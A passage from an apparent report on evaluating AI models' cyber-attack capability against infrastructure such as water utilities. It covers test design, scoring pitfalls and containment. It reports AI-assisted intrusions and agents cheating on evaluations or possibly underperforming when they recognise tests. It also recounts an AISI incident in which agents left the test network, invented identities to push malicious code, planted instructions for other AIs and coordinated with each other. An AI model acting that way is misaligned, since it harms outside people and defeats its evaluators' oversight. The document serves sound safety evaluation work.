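| Real controllers, simulated process | £20,000 to £200,000 per copy | Real flaws and timing; approximate physics | The agent can ruin a controller but can't flood a room |
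| Full physical rig | £1 million or more, plus staff for every run | Highest, though usually smaller and tidier than a working plant | Pressure, electricity and chemicals can injure people, so the rig needs shut-offs that no computer can override |

Testing on a rig also takes up much of a short access window. If each attack lasted two hours and resetting the equipment took four more, 30 attempts would take 180 hours, or more than four working weeks. Evaluators could run the same attempts on ten simulated copies in an afternoon.

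It would make sense for evaluators to run most attempts in simulation and repeat the successful command sequences on real controllers. If only 8 of 20 sequences worked there, they would know the simulation was too easy. They would use the full rig for the few questions that software can't answer, such as whether a pump that an agent repeatedly switches on and off would break before its protection stopped it.

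### How far AI-assisted attackers have got at real utilities

In January 2026, an unknown attacker broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility serving Monterrey, Mexico. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* examines the intrusion, which was part of a campaign against several Mexican government organisations. The attacker used Claude to write and improve tools and to do much of the technical work, and used OpenAI's models to analyse the stolen data.

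While exploring the network, Claude found a server that connected the office to the industrial equipment. It assessed the server as a valuable target that might lead to the control system. The attacker had not set out to attack industrial equipment and showed little knowledge of it, but Claude then researched the product and tried many passwords. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got into the control system.

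Threat models need to allow for AI turning a data thief into a possible control-system attacker, as happened at Monterrey when the AI identified the opportunity. The earlier table for the imaginary water utility assumed that criminals would look for files and backups, and that only a hostile state would attack the pumps.

In August 2026, the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned in *Defending an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* that attackers were using AI-generated programs against controllers at American facilities in water, energy, manufacturing and other sectors. The programs could read and change the controllers' data. The affected products included safety controllers, the kind of equipment that Triton attacked.

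The agencies judged that the attackers were probably gathering information and developing their methods to prepare for later disruption. They listed damaged equipment and safety incidents as possible results but didn't report either. The advisory names no country. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) discusses the advisory alongside earlier US warnings about Iranian hackers and early-August reports that suspected Iranian state-backed hackers had targeted water systems in several states.

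Between the two cases, AI-assisted attackers moved from the edge of a control system to the controllers themselves, but neither account describes a physical effect. This difference doesn't establish a trend, because the Monterrey attacker had to get through an office network, while the American campaign picked controllers that were exposed to the internet or poorly separated from other networks.

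### Why infrastructure may be closer to harm than the tests suggest

An attacker can skip the step that stopped GPT-5.5 in Cooling Tower if the controllers are already on the internet. Geller (2026), in *Internet exposure of AI tools, ICS devices continues to grow*, reports that the number of exposed industrial devices was still rising in October, after the summer's attacks and warnings. A model that is poor at crossing an office network could still be dangerous to the owners of these devices.

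An attacker can also cause an outage without accessing an industrial controller. In 2021, criminals locked office computers at Colonial Pipeline, and the company responded by shutting down one of America's main fuel pipelines for several days. Many current models could probably break into a weakly defended company's office computers and lock them. Evaluators who count only commands sent to machinery would record no physical effect from such an attack, even if it led to fuel shortages.

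Attackers who reach the control system may not need to understand its protocols. In 2015, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, partly by operating the electricity companies' control screens. These screens label the equipment for staff, and an AI agent that can read them can use the same labels.

Sabin notes that industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic and commands, so even a failed attack could disrupt them. An agent that tries hundreds of commands on a simulated controller may score zero, even though the same behaviour could stop a real, old pump.

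### Why serious physical harm may be further away

The Ukrainian companies restored power within hours, largely by sending staff to switch equipment by hand. Test ranges usually lack such staff, as well as the stored water, spare pumps and mobile generators that help a real utility keep running.

To cause lasting damage, an attacker who has gained access must also push the process outside its safe limits, keep it there and stop the protection systems from working, often without a chance to practise on the same equipment. The agencies' August advisory describes attackers who were still testing their methods on particular models of controller. They would have had less need to experiment if AI had already made reliable physical attacks easy, though a state saving its access for a crisis might look the same from outside.

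Dragos concluded that current AI models provided no new abilities specific to industrial systems, and that real attackers had not shown the autonomous disruption feared in some public discussion. Its main evidence came from an intrusion in early 2026, so its conclusion about the models may be out of date. Booz Allen's agents moved equipment in October, but in a laboratory and towards objectives that the company had set and knew to be possible.

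AI-enabled attacks that cause short outages are probably closer than the control-system scores suggest, because attackers can cause an outage from an office network or by interfering clumsily with an exposed device. Attacks that poison water or wreck turbines seem further away, since no public test has shown an AI agent overcoming a realistic plant's safety equipment, process limits and staff all at once.

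### What this means for the water utility

The August advisory gives special attention to remote contractors like the utility's, because owners may not realise that an outside company has left their controllers exposed. Suppose an agent could get from the office to the control system 30% of the time and, once there, stop the pumps 50% of the time. It would succeed in 15% of attacks that began in the office, but in 50% of attacks if the contractor's equipment left the controllers open to the internet. Closing that connection would cut the attacker's chance of success by more than two-thirds, whatever model the attacker used.

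Benny Czarny, the head of the security company OPSWAT, made the same point to Infosecurity Magazine, saying that AI makes the problem more urgent but that the main lesson is to stop giving attackers a path to critical systems. The server that copies pressure readings to the office is another such path. The utility could replace the server's connection with a device that physically allows data to travel only outwards. This would protect the pumps from an intruder in the office even if the AI found the server as quickly as Claude did in Monterrey.

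Some protection for customers doesn't depend on computers. If the chlorine pump is too small to add a dangerous amount, no command can make it do so. Staff who practise running the pumps by hand can limit the effect of an attack on the controllers to a few hours of extra work, provided they reach the stations before the reservoirs empty. Because the utility has two IT staff, it will probably benefit more from these measures than from trying to detect an agent that needs only 16 minutes.

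An evaluator could test all this with real controllers and a simulated water supply. Ten attempts would start on the billing clerk's computer, ten at the contractor's connection and ten inside the control system. An experienced operator would sit at the screens and could send staff to the stations. The evaluator would measure how many hours customers went without safe water, and separately count how many times the managers shut the system down themselves.

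## Checking that a test neither understates nor overstates capability

If an agent fails to stop the utility's pumps in all ten attempts, the model may lack the skill, or the evaluator may have cut it off too early, given it poor tools or failed to notice that it was refusing to attack. Successes can mislead too, because an agent may have found the answer online or used a security gap that a real utility wouldn't have. Evaluators have to check how a score came about before anyone relies on it.

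### Attempts that end too early

When an agent uses up its token budget, it stops and the scoring program records a failure. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens on AISI's first two ranges improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. The larger budget required no extra skill from the person running the agent, so an attacker could get the same improvement by paying for more tokens.

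Small token budgets affect long tasks most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in line with the time a human expert would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. No model completed The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. If the minimum kept rising at the rates AISI measured, an attack that would take an expert 100 hours would need at least 90 to 150 million tokens. Evaluators can use such an estimate to choose a first budget.

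A low token budget can also make progress look slower. When AISI raised its usual limit of 2.5 million tokens per task to 50 million, the 80% horizon of the best models rose from about 2 hours to 14, and the past year's trend was about 60% steeper. At that rate, a horizon that seemed to double every 4.7 months would be doubling about every 2.9 months.

To see whether a budget is large enough, evaluators can plot the success rate against the tokens used. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measure how fast the curve is still rising when the attempts end:

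g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2

Here B is the budget, y is the score at a given budget, and g is the growth in percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens. They call growth below 1 point weak. Suppose an agent succeeds in 40% of attempts within 50 million tokens and 46% within 100 million. Then g is 6/0.301, or about 20 points, so 46% is only a lower bound.

All ten models that AISI ran on its short hacking tasks were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, as were three of the five it ran on The Last Ones range at 100 million. The other two had levelled off, so AISI's earlier finding of no plateau doesn't hold for every model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had probably reached the limit of its ability, while the newer version of Mythos Preview was already completing most of the range.

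The 1-point limit is hard to apply to a cyber range because it means a gain of only 0.3 points when the budget doubles, while one extra success in ten attempts changes the completion rate by 10 points. It would be more practical to stop when two successive doublings bring no new progress and the logs show the agent repeating failed approaches. Cost is rarely a reason to stop earlier on short tasks. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that, with a 50-million limit, AISI paid about $10 for an average attempt and less than $60 for the most expensive.

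### Weak harnesses

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) ranks 18 models by averaging two scores, one for finding flaws in compiled software and one for progress through an attack on a defended company network. The models issued commands one at a time, without a harness to supply tools or keep them on task. Claude Mythos came first with 80 points, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13. Sonnet "rivaled" Mythos when Booz Allen gave it an attack harness.

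The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* points out that Booz Allen published the ranking alongside a product it sells for disrupting autonomous attacks. The Next Web says the harness closed a 67-point gap, but Booz Allen gave no score for Sonnet with the harness. Sonnet had scored zero for finding flaws, so if the harness helped only with the network attack and raised that score to Mythos's 86, Sonnet's average would be 43, enough for fourth place.

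Even that would be a very large gain from software alone, and it makes the original ranking a poor guide to what attackers could do with these models. Booz Allen has not tested open-weight models with an optimised harness, the combination criminals can obtain most easily.

Improving the harness is part of elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability in a test. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as training with 5 to 20 times more computing power. AISI's researchers start with a baseline and a small pilot, fix obvious failures, and record which changes helped and which didn't.

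Elicitation can also make a score too high. An evaluator who keeps adjusting the instructions until a model solves a particular set of tasks may end up with a harness that suits those tasks and few others. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of government AI institutes, recommends dividing the tasks into separate groups. Evaluators explore with two to five tasks, tune the set-up on 70% to 80%, and keep the remaining 20% to 30% unseen until the final scoring.

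Of AISI's 70 comparison tasks, this would leave only about 17 for the final score, too few for a precise result. Evaluators could instead tune the harness on old tasks that no longer distinguish the best models. A range can't be divided this way, but they could tune the harness on The Last Ones and then use it unchanged on a different network.

### Refusals and technical faults

AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examines 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 hacking puzzles. One model didn't engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. It often submitted a refusal as its answer, and it used the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Other models started work but later declared the task impossible or asked the user for help. The scoring program counted all of these attempts as failures. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI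 agents* (2026) also lists this problem among the threats to such tests.

If a model succeeds in 20% of all attempts and refuses 30%, it succeeds in about 29% of the attempts it doesn't refuse (0.20/0.70). That is a fair estimate of its ability only if it refuses easy and hard tasks equally often, so it is better to repeat the refused attempts with a version that has no safeguards. In Booz Allen's test, OpenAI's general model refused a task that required stealth, but a related model tuned for cyber work carried it out.

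How a provider runs the model can also lower its score. NAAIMES warns that providers may offer the same model with different limits on how much text it can consider at once, or run it with less precise arithmetic. Running a few tasks and comparing the results with published scores should reveal a serious fault.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in real use, and if it underperforms, giving it more attempts won't correct the score. NAAIMES advises evaluators to report any written sign that a model recognised the test. A lack of such signs proves little, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Evaluators can also compare results on more and less realistic versions of the same task. Similar scores are mildly reassuring, while a large difference means neither score should be treated as the model's limit.

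### Shortcuts and leaked answers

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as achieving the goal through an action that breaks the rules or falls outside the task. Every model AISI checked sometimes tried to cheat. The models often didn't mention the cheating in their written reasoning, and when asked afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI therefore has people review the transcripts for its published results, and it knows of no successful cheating in those results.

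Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched CAISI's old logs for cheating. In 4.8% of the logs from an internal test of known flaws, the agent passed by crashing the server instead of exploiting the flaw. In 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles, the agent passed after finding a solution online. These rates are lower bounds, and even a low rate can matter. If a model scored 10% and 4.8 points came from crashing servers, its score without those passes would be 5.2%.

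Evaluators also have to decide how to count attempts in which the model cheats. METR (2026) estimated a 50% time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks of about 11 hours when it counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, equivalent to around 19 months of progress if the horizon doubles every 4.2 months. METR considered none of the three estimates reliable. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most.

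It is better to consider whether a real target would have the same gap, then close it and repeat the affected attempts. Someone attacking a particular utility wouldn't find a published solution. Crashing a server doesn't demonstrate the skill Hamin and Edelman's test was meant to measure, but an attacker might want to crash a pump controller. The misconfigured router in Zero Energy is harder to classify because real networks contain similar mistakes.

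In July, NIST announced a programme to limit memorised answers by testing models on data their developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Harnesses can also leak answers. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found that an agent that came with TAU-bench, a public test, had examples from the test in its instructions. The researchers noticed this only after they had finished evaluating the agent.

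### Easy targets and slow experts

Planted weaknesses can make a model look better at finding flaws than it is. Booz Allen reports that models of every kind scored near the maximum on a small program with a planted flaw. It says that all nine leading models it tested scored zero on a genuine flaw in a large software library, but in the same paragraph it says that Anthropic's best models identified that flaw and that Mythos 5 could exploit it. The Next Web noticed the contradiction, which Booz Allen's text doesn't resolve. Either way, most of the models that could find the planted flaw missed the real one.

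Until evaluators can include the active defenders that Sperisen and colleagues call for, they should report that any success was on an undefended network.

If human experts were twice as fast as the evaluators estimated, a model's correct time horizon would be half the reported one. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the error would make a model look 4.7 months more advanced than it is. The same proportional error on every task wouldn't affect the measured rate of progress, but overestimating expert times only on the long tasks would make progress look too fast.

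### What ten attempts can establish

If a model completes a range in 3 of 10 attempts, the exact 95% interval for its success rate excludes rates that would make this result very surprising. The chance of three or more successes is 2.5% at the interval's lower end, and the chance of three or fewer is 2.5% at its upper end.

| Result | Exact 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
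| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

For 12 successes in 12 attempts, the lower end is the success rate p at which p¹² = 0.025, or about 0.74. Even a perfect record on Zero Energy is therefore compatible with GPT-6.2 Astra failing about one attempt in four.

One version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and the other in 6 of 10. If they were equally capable, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 37% of the time. If their true success rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

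Evaluators can also miss a real ability by requiring too many successes. McFadyen and colleagues count a model as able to do a task only if it succeeds in at least two of five attempts. This excludes lucky one-off solutions, which makes sense when comparing generations of models. But a model with a 30% success rate would fail this test slightly more than half the time, and an attacker could do a lot of damage with such a model. When testing for dangerous abilities, evaluators should count one success as enough if they can confirm from the logs that it was genuine.

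### Why one network says little about others

The interval of 74% to 100% applies only to Zero Energy. Running the same attack another hundred times would show more precisely how often GPT-6.2 Astra beats that network, but not whether the network has some feature that suits the model. If Zero Energy were chosen at random from a group of similar networks, a perfect record on it would establish with 95% confidence only that the model could beat at least 2.5% of them. Beating five randomly chosen networks would raise that minimum to 48%, and beating ten would raise it to 69%.

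Suppose a model's average success rate across networks like the utility's is 50%, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points between networks. If an evaluator tests m networks with n attempts on each, the standard error of the estimated average is:

√(0.30²/m + 0.16/(mn))

The 0.16 is the average variance of a single attempt on a given network. Running more attempts per network reduces only the second term, while testing more networks reduces both.

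| Test | Total attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One network, 10 attempts | 10 | 33 points |
| One network, 100 attempts | 100 | 30 points |
| Ten networks, 1 attempt each | 10 | 16 points |
| Ten networks, 10 attempts each | 100 | 10 points |

Ten attempts spread across ten networks give a better estimate of capability than a hundred attempts on one network. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST, 2026) describes models that separate variation between attempts from variation between tasks and estimate how difficult each task is.

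Building ten ranges like Zero Energy would be very expensive. Evaluators could save money by varying the software, passwords and layout of a few basic designs, but networks from the same design would share its peculiarities and so provide less evidence than independent ones. Evaluators would also need to base the designs on real utilities, because the calculations above assume a random sample, not a selection of networks that are easy to build.

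### Finding the errors

Before each batch of attempts, a human or a simple script should carry out the intended attack to confirm that it works. AISI once tested a model on a misconfigured task that was impossible to solve. If builders plant a flaw, they should also make a control copy without it. An agent that succeeds on the control copy has used a different route.

To help find problems with the test itself, an evaluator could run two control models with known scores, one weak and one strong, every time the harness or network changes. If the strong model starts failing, the network may be broken. If the weak model starts doing well, either the new harness is better or the answers have leaked, and the evaluator should be able to tell which from the transcripts.

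People can't read every transcript, and NIST warns that spot checks may miss rare cheating. If 4.8% of transcripts contain cheating, someone who reads 20 at random will miss it 37% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, they would need to read 61 transcripts, or about 1,000 if the rate were 0.3%. CAISI therefore uses AI reviewers. Its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains that the reviewers compare each transcript with a list of known shortcuts for that test and can also flag other unintended solutions. People should still read every success that would affect a decision, along with a random sample of failures and of transcripts the AI reviewers passed, to find out how much the reviewers miss.

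| Error | How it shows in the logs | What to change | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget too small | Agent is still making progress when it runs out of tokens | Double the budget | Two doublings bring no further progress |
| Weak harness | Failed commands, forgotten passwords, repeated plans | Repair tools and memory; try a second harness | Two rounds of changes bring no gain on the tuning tasks |
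| Refusals | Apologies, requests for help, no commands | Use a version without safeguards | Refusals are too rare to affect the result |
| Too few attempts | Results differ widely between attempts | Run more, preferably on more networks | The whole interval is on one side of the threshold |
| Test recognition | Comments about being tested, or no sign at all | Compare more and less realistic versions | Scores agree; otherwise report the doubt |
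| Memorised or leaked answers | A correct answer appears with little work | Use new tasks; block the internet; inspect the harness | Scores on old and new tasks of equal difficulty agree |
| Unintended shortcuts | Success without the expected steps | Close the gap and repeat | People have checked every success that counts |
| Planted weaknesses | Agent tries only textbook flaws | Add real flaws and targets with no known flaw | Results on real flaws are precise enough to report separately |
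| No defenders | Many alerts and no response | Add monitoring and people who respond | Defenders perform as they would at the real target |
| Slow human baselines | Experts finish well before the estimated time | Time more experts, with the same tools as the agent | Another expert's time barely changes the horizon |

Evaluators can also stop trying to draw out more ability once a model has clearly crossed the threshold, because a higher score wouldn't change the decision. If a model remains below the threshold, they need to keep trying, since the low score may be their own fault.

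### Best effort, average or what an attacker could afford

A model that succeeds in 30% of attempts would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 97% of the time, if the attempts were independent. Both figures are accurate, but which one is more relevant depends on the attacker. The average success rate matters more to a gang with hundreds of possible victims, while the chance of at least one success matters more to a state that can keep trying against one utility unnoticed. If the first failure would alert the defenders, the chance of success on the first attempt matters most.

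The budget should also match the attacker's. McFadyen and colleagues explain that results at high budgets indicate what well-funded groups could achieve, and results at low budgets what everyone else could. Irregular proposed using the cost per success to judge whether an attack is affordable. The figures below are invented.

| Token limit | Success rate | Average cost per attempt | Cost per success |
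|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 2% | £8 | £400 |
| 50 million | 20% | £30 | £150 |
| 100 million | 25% | £50 | £200 |

AISI suggests that evaluators look for the budget with the lowest cost per success, here 50 million tokens. A criminal would probably choose this budget, but a state determined to stop one utility's pumps would pay for the higher success rate at 100 million. An evaluator who stopped at 50 million would underestimate what the state could do.

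The best-effort result is the right one for deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, because attackers may have months to improve on what the evaluator managed in a few weeks. The average result with a cheap model and a freely available harness is more informative about the risk to the water utility this year, but it will go out of date sooner. If the price of tokens halved every year, an attempt that costs £400 now would cost £50 in three years, so evaluators would need to repeat the calculation whenever prices fall or a better harness becomes freely available.

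## Keeping dangerous tests contained

To measure the most a model can do, evaluators switch off its safeguards, give it hacking tools and let it keep trying for hours or days. If the practice network has any path to the internet, the model can attack real organisations, and may do so without anyone asking it to. Unreleased models increase the danger because they may not have finished their safety training, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (2026).

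### What happened at AISI

In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times on two simulated networks, using seven models. It switched off the developers' misuse filters and gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, disclosed that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of the runs.

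In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them to run malicious code, and planted instructions where it expected other AI systems to follow them. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents used the accounts and material it left behind.

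The most serious attempts failed, in large part because of people outside AISI. A maintainer refused the code, and a suspicious member of the public opened it only in an isolated environment. Some actions had a limited effect outside the test, but AISI found no resulting harm.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July and gone unnoticed for up to three days. General security monitoring caught it, because AISI had no dedicated monitoring of the test as it ran. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said that relying on detection after an incident "will not be enough" (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*).

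Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The runs were not independent, because some agents built on what earlier ones had left online, so these rates are a poor guide to how often either model would misbehave elsewhere.

The agents went outside the permitted network while trying to solve the challenge. In some runs, faulty instructions led them to believe that they couldn't solve it within that network, but in others they had everything they needed. OpenAI says that the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off-limits, but not what the agents were allowed to do on the internet. AISI had not thought that instructions about internet use were clearly necessary for models with safety training. It was also unsure when the agents understood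 that their actions were real, though the harm to a victim would be the same either way.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents that summer in which models acted on outside systems during tests, according to Sibenco.

### What AISI changed before resuming

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most of its testing in the week of 1 October, after making changes with help from the NCSC, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

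The first change restricted agents' internet access, which used to be standard in this kind of test. Staff now have to justify granting it, and AISI committed to giving its cyber ranges the detailed network controls it already had on its other tests.

AISI also introduced live monitoring that can flag or block actions outside a test's scope. This is harder than monitoring an ordinary office, because an agent in a hacking test is supposed to behave like an intruder. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that existing tools also flag most of the attacks that are part of the test. Agents reached real systems in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns.

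Suppose a monitor catches every real incident but wrongly flags 1% of ordinary runs. If 1 run in 10,000 involves an incident, staff will investigate about 100 false alarms for each real one. A firewall that blocks every destination not on an approved list avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on inferring what the agent is trying to do.

Monitoring may also become less reliable. Evaluators often use one AI model to review another's actions and written reasoning, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this possible are weakening. Live monitoring is therefore better used as a second barrier than as the only one.

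The third change was in how AISI designs tests. It now assumes that a capable model may try to go beyond its task, and limits in advance what the model could do in that case. In August, AISI also promised extra checks that each task is described correctly and can be solved in the intended way.

AISI also worked on how it makes risk decisions during testing. It had accepted open internet access with earlier models and, by its own account, hadn't reconsidered this quickly enough as models improved. Making a new decision for each model would prevent this delay. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, so a set-up that was safe enough for those models might not be for Astra.

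This was the first phase of the work, and AISI had resumed most, but not all, of its testing. In August it had also begun checking past tests for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed, and was discussing an independent review with METR. It hasn't established how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

AISI stopped the tests on 28 July and resumed them about nine weeks later. OpenAI released Astra during the pause. AISI could still test Astra in simulations before the release, but an evaluator loses some early warning when it has to shut down its most realistic tests.

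### Official guidance on test environments

Australia published *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) on 12 November, mainly for the senior staff who authorise tests. The guidance covers higher-risk testing, in which an agent can run code or use tools, passwords or networks, or in which evaluators have reduced its safeguards. It recommends that they:

- work out beforehand how the agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access;
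- limit its permissions and give it short-lived passwords and keys that staff can quickly cancel;
- rehearse an emergency shutdown, so that operators know they can isolate the systems or stop the test;
- fix weaknesses and use what they learn from incidents in later tests.

It also warns against relying only on instructions to the model or its built-in safeguards. In July, AISI had relied partly on safety training, which was not enough. Better instructions might have prevented some of the 19 actions, but would not have stopped an agent that ignored them.

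The American guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026), gives more technical detail on some of these points. The agencies recommend restricting network access to an approved list of destinations where possible, routing all traffic through a monitored gateway, discarding machines after one use, and limiting communication between agents. In July, blocking public websites would have been more useful than limiting communication between agents in preventing them from sharing accounts, because the offers of help appeared on those websites.

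The American agencies tell evaluators to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. Evaluators should therefore plan for at least one control to fail and place another behind it. The agencies also want evaluators to record near misses, which are events that could easily have become incidents. For example, if an agent tries to reach 50 forbidden addresses and the firewall blocks every attempt, no harm is done, but the attempts show what would have happened if the firewall had been off.

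AISI's changes are broadly consistent with both documents. The American practices are voluntary, however, so they mostly help evaluators who already intend to be careful.

### Realism without the open internet

Real attackers look up published flaws, download tools and read about their victims. Irregular argues that without controlled internet access, some test scenarios are less realistic and may understate what criminals could do with the model after its release. By contrast, Harpreet Sidhu, who leads Accenture's cybersecurity work, says that physically disconnecting test systems "isn't optional anymore" (quoted in Alspach, 2026, *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*).

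An evaluator can test an open-weight model with no outside network connection. Testing a closed model requires either a link to the developer or a copy of the model inside the sealed facility. If a link is needed, the test harness can use it to exchange text with the model while the practice machines have no connection to outside networks.

Evaluators can replace much of what an attacker would use the internet for, but each substitute loses something.

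| Substitute | What the agent can still do | What the test loses |
|---|---|---|
| Stored copies of manuals, code and lists of known flaws | Look things up and install common tools | Anything the evaluators didn't think to store, and anything published since |
| Simulated outside services, such as email or a code-sharing site | Open accounts, send messages and upload files | The faults and security checks of the real services, and natural replies from people |
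| An AI model that plays the whole environment | Attempt almost anything, with no real effect | Proof that an attack would work on real software |
| Approved websites through a monitored gateway | Read current material | Sites missing from the list; some danger also remains, especially if the agent can post or upload |

AISI used the third substitute, an AI playing the water utility's server, for its simulated tests of Astra. This was a good way to find out what Astra would attempt, because that depends on the model's behaviour. It would be a bad way to find out whether Astra could break into the utility, because the AI's responses would be guesses at how the real server responds.

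The substitutes can also reveal to an agent that it is being tested. In one AISI experiment, an agent worked out from its surroundings and its knowledge of AISI's work that it was inside a sealed test. An agent that finds an internet with only 200 websites may reach the same conclusion. But open access, besides endangering outsiders, can expose sensitive information, because an agent can include it in requests to outside services. If the task came from secret intelligence, a single web search could reveal it.

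Evaluators also need to be careful with the names in a test. Irregular invented a company for one of its scenarios, and the name matched a real website. Internet access was on by mistake, and a few agents broke into the real site, thinking it was part of the test. The same faulty test affected several of Irregular's customers. Anyone who invents a water utility for a test should check its name before every run, since someone could register a matching website at any time. Internet standards reserve a few endings, such as ".test", that no real website can use. These endings are safer, but they make it easier for an agent to recognise the test.

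The best approach is probably to start with a sealed test and open it only if the result is unclear. Both Astra models beat Zero Energy without internet access, so having it could hardly have changed the conclusion. If an agent fails a sealed test, the evaluators can check the logs to see what it tried to download. If it failed in eight of ten attempts, for example, and in five of those failures it had requested a public tool that wasn't there, they could check the tool, add it to the stored copies and repeat the test. They would need the gateway only if the agent still failed and they had reason to think current online material would help it.

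### When containment fails

Evaluators should first stop every related run, including those that seem normal. AISI also withdrew its staff's access to the most capable models while it investigated. Evaluators should save the logs and a copy of each machine before cleaning anything up. Otherwise, they may never learn who else was affected.

Evaluators then have to tell the victims, who may not know that anything happened. AISI told GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, and the two worked together to remove what the agent had left and notify the users it had contacted. Victims also need a way to reach the evaluator. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a channel for outsiders to report incidents. Including a contact address in the test traffic would also help, where this didn't spoil the test.

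AISI told the public about the problem a week after discovering it, which is fast for a serious security incident, and on 23 October it published a further analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. Irregular published its own account only after all the relevant customers had commented publicly. A contractor has good reason to respect its customers' confidentiality, but other evaluators may be running the same faulty set-up while it waits. Contracts could allow a contractor to share the technical cause immediately without naming the customer.

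Outside review also makes a public account more credible. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new tools. An evaluator can't easily dispel that suspicion by investigating itself.

Legal liability is less clear. Britain's Computer Misuse Act and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act mainly target people who knowingly or intentionally enter a system without permission. If an evaluator's agent breaks into a stranger's system, the evaluator didn't choose the victim or intend the break-in, so a prosecution would probably be difficult. It would be easier if prosecutors could prove that the evaluator knew what the agent was doing and let it continue. The agent could also reach systems in a country with stricter laws.

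A victim could also sue for losses, but would have to persuade a court that the evaluator should have foreseen them. The disclosures of summer 2026 make that argument much stronger against anyone who repeats the same mistakes. Evaluators, developers and contractors can agree in advance who would pay, but their agreement wouldn't normally stop the victim from suing.

### Conditions for starting a high-risk test

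An evaluator should not start a high-risk test until:

1. Someone outside the test team has approved it in writing, for a particular model, harness and network. The approval lapses if any of these changes.
2. The practice machines have no route to the internet, or the approval explains why stored copies and simulated services can't answer the question.
3. Staff have tried to reach a forbidden address from inside the network, and confirmed that the firewall blocked the attempt and the alarm sounded.
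4. A person or a simple script has completed the task by the intended route, using the same instructions and tools as the agent.
5. The instructions state which systems the agent may attack and forbid it to contact anyone outside the test. No other control depends on the agent obeying them.
6. Every password and key works only inside the test and expires soon after it ends.
7. Staff have checked that day that no name or address in the test belongs to a real organisation.
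8. Somebody with authority to stop the test is on duty for as long as any agent is running. A run as long as GPT-6 Astra's median on Zero Energy would need cover for nearly two days and nights.
9. The team has rehearsed a full shutdown on this network and measured how long it takes.
10. The team has up-to-date contacts for the developer, the national cyber agency and the main online services, and has decided who will tell victims and the public if something goes wrong.

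## Turning test results into an estimate of national risk

Even if a model completes its attack on a simulated network in every attempt, the risk to a country's water or electricity supply still depends on who has the model, how often they would use it against infrastructure and how many real operators resemble the simulation. It also depends on how often defenders would stop the attack or repair the damage in time, and on what an outage would cost. Analysts can use model tests to estimate some of these factors, but they need intelligence, industry data and expert judgement for the rest.

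### Expected harm at the water utility

Expected harm is the average loss per year. For each combination of attacker and target, the analyst multiplies three numbers, then adds up the results:

H = Σ (N × P × C)

N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and C is the cost of a success. N depends on who has the model and what they want. A range score helps to estimate P, as do the differences between the range and the real network. C depends heavily on how quickly staff can restore the service.

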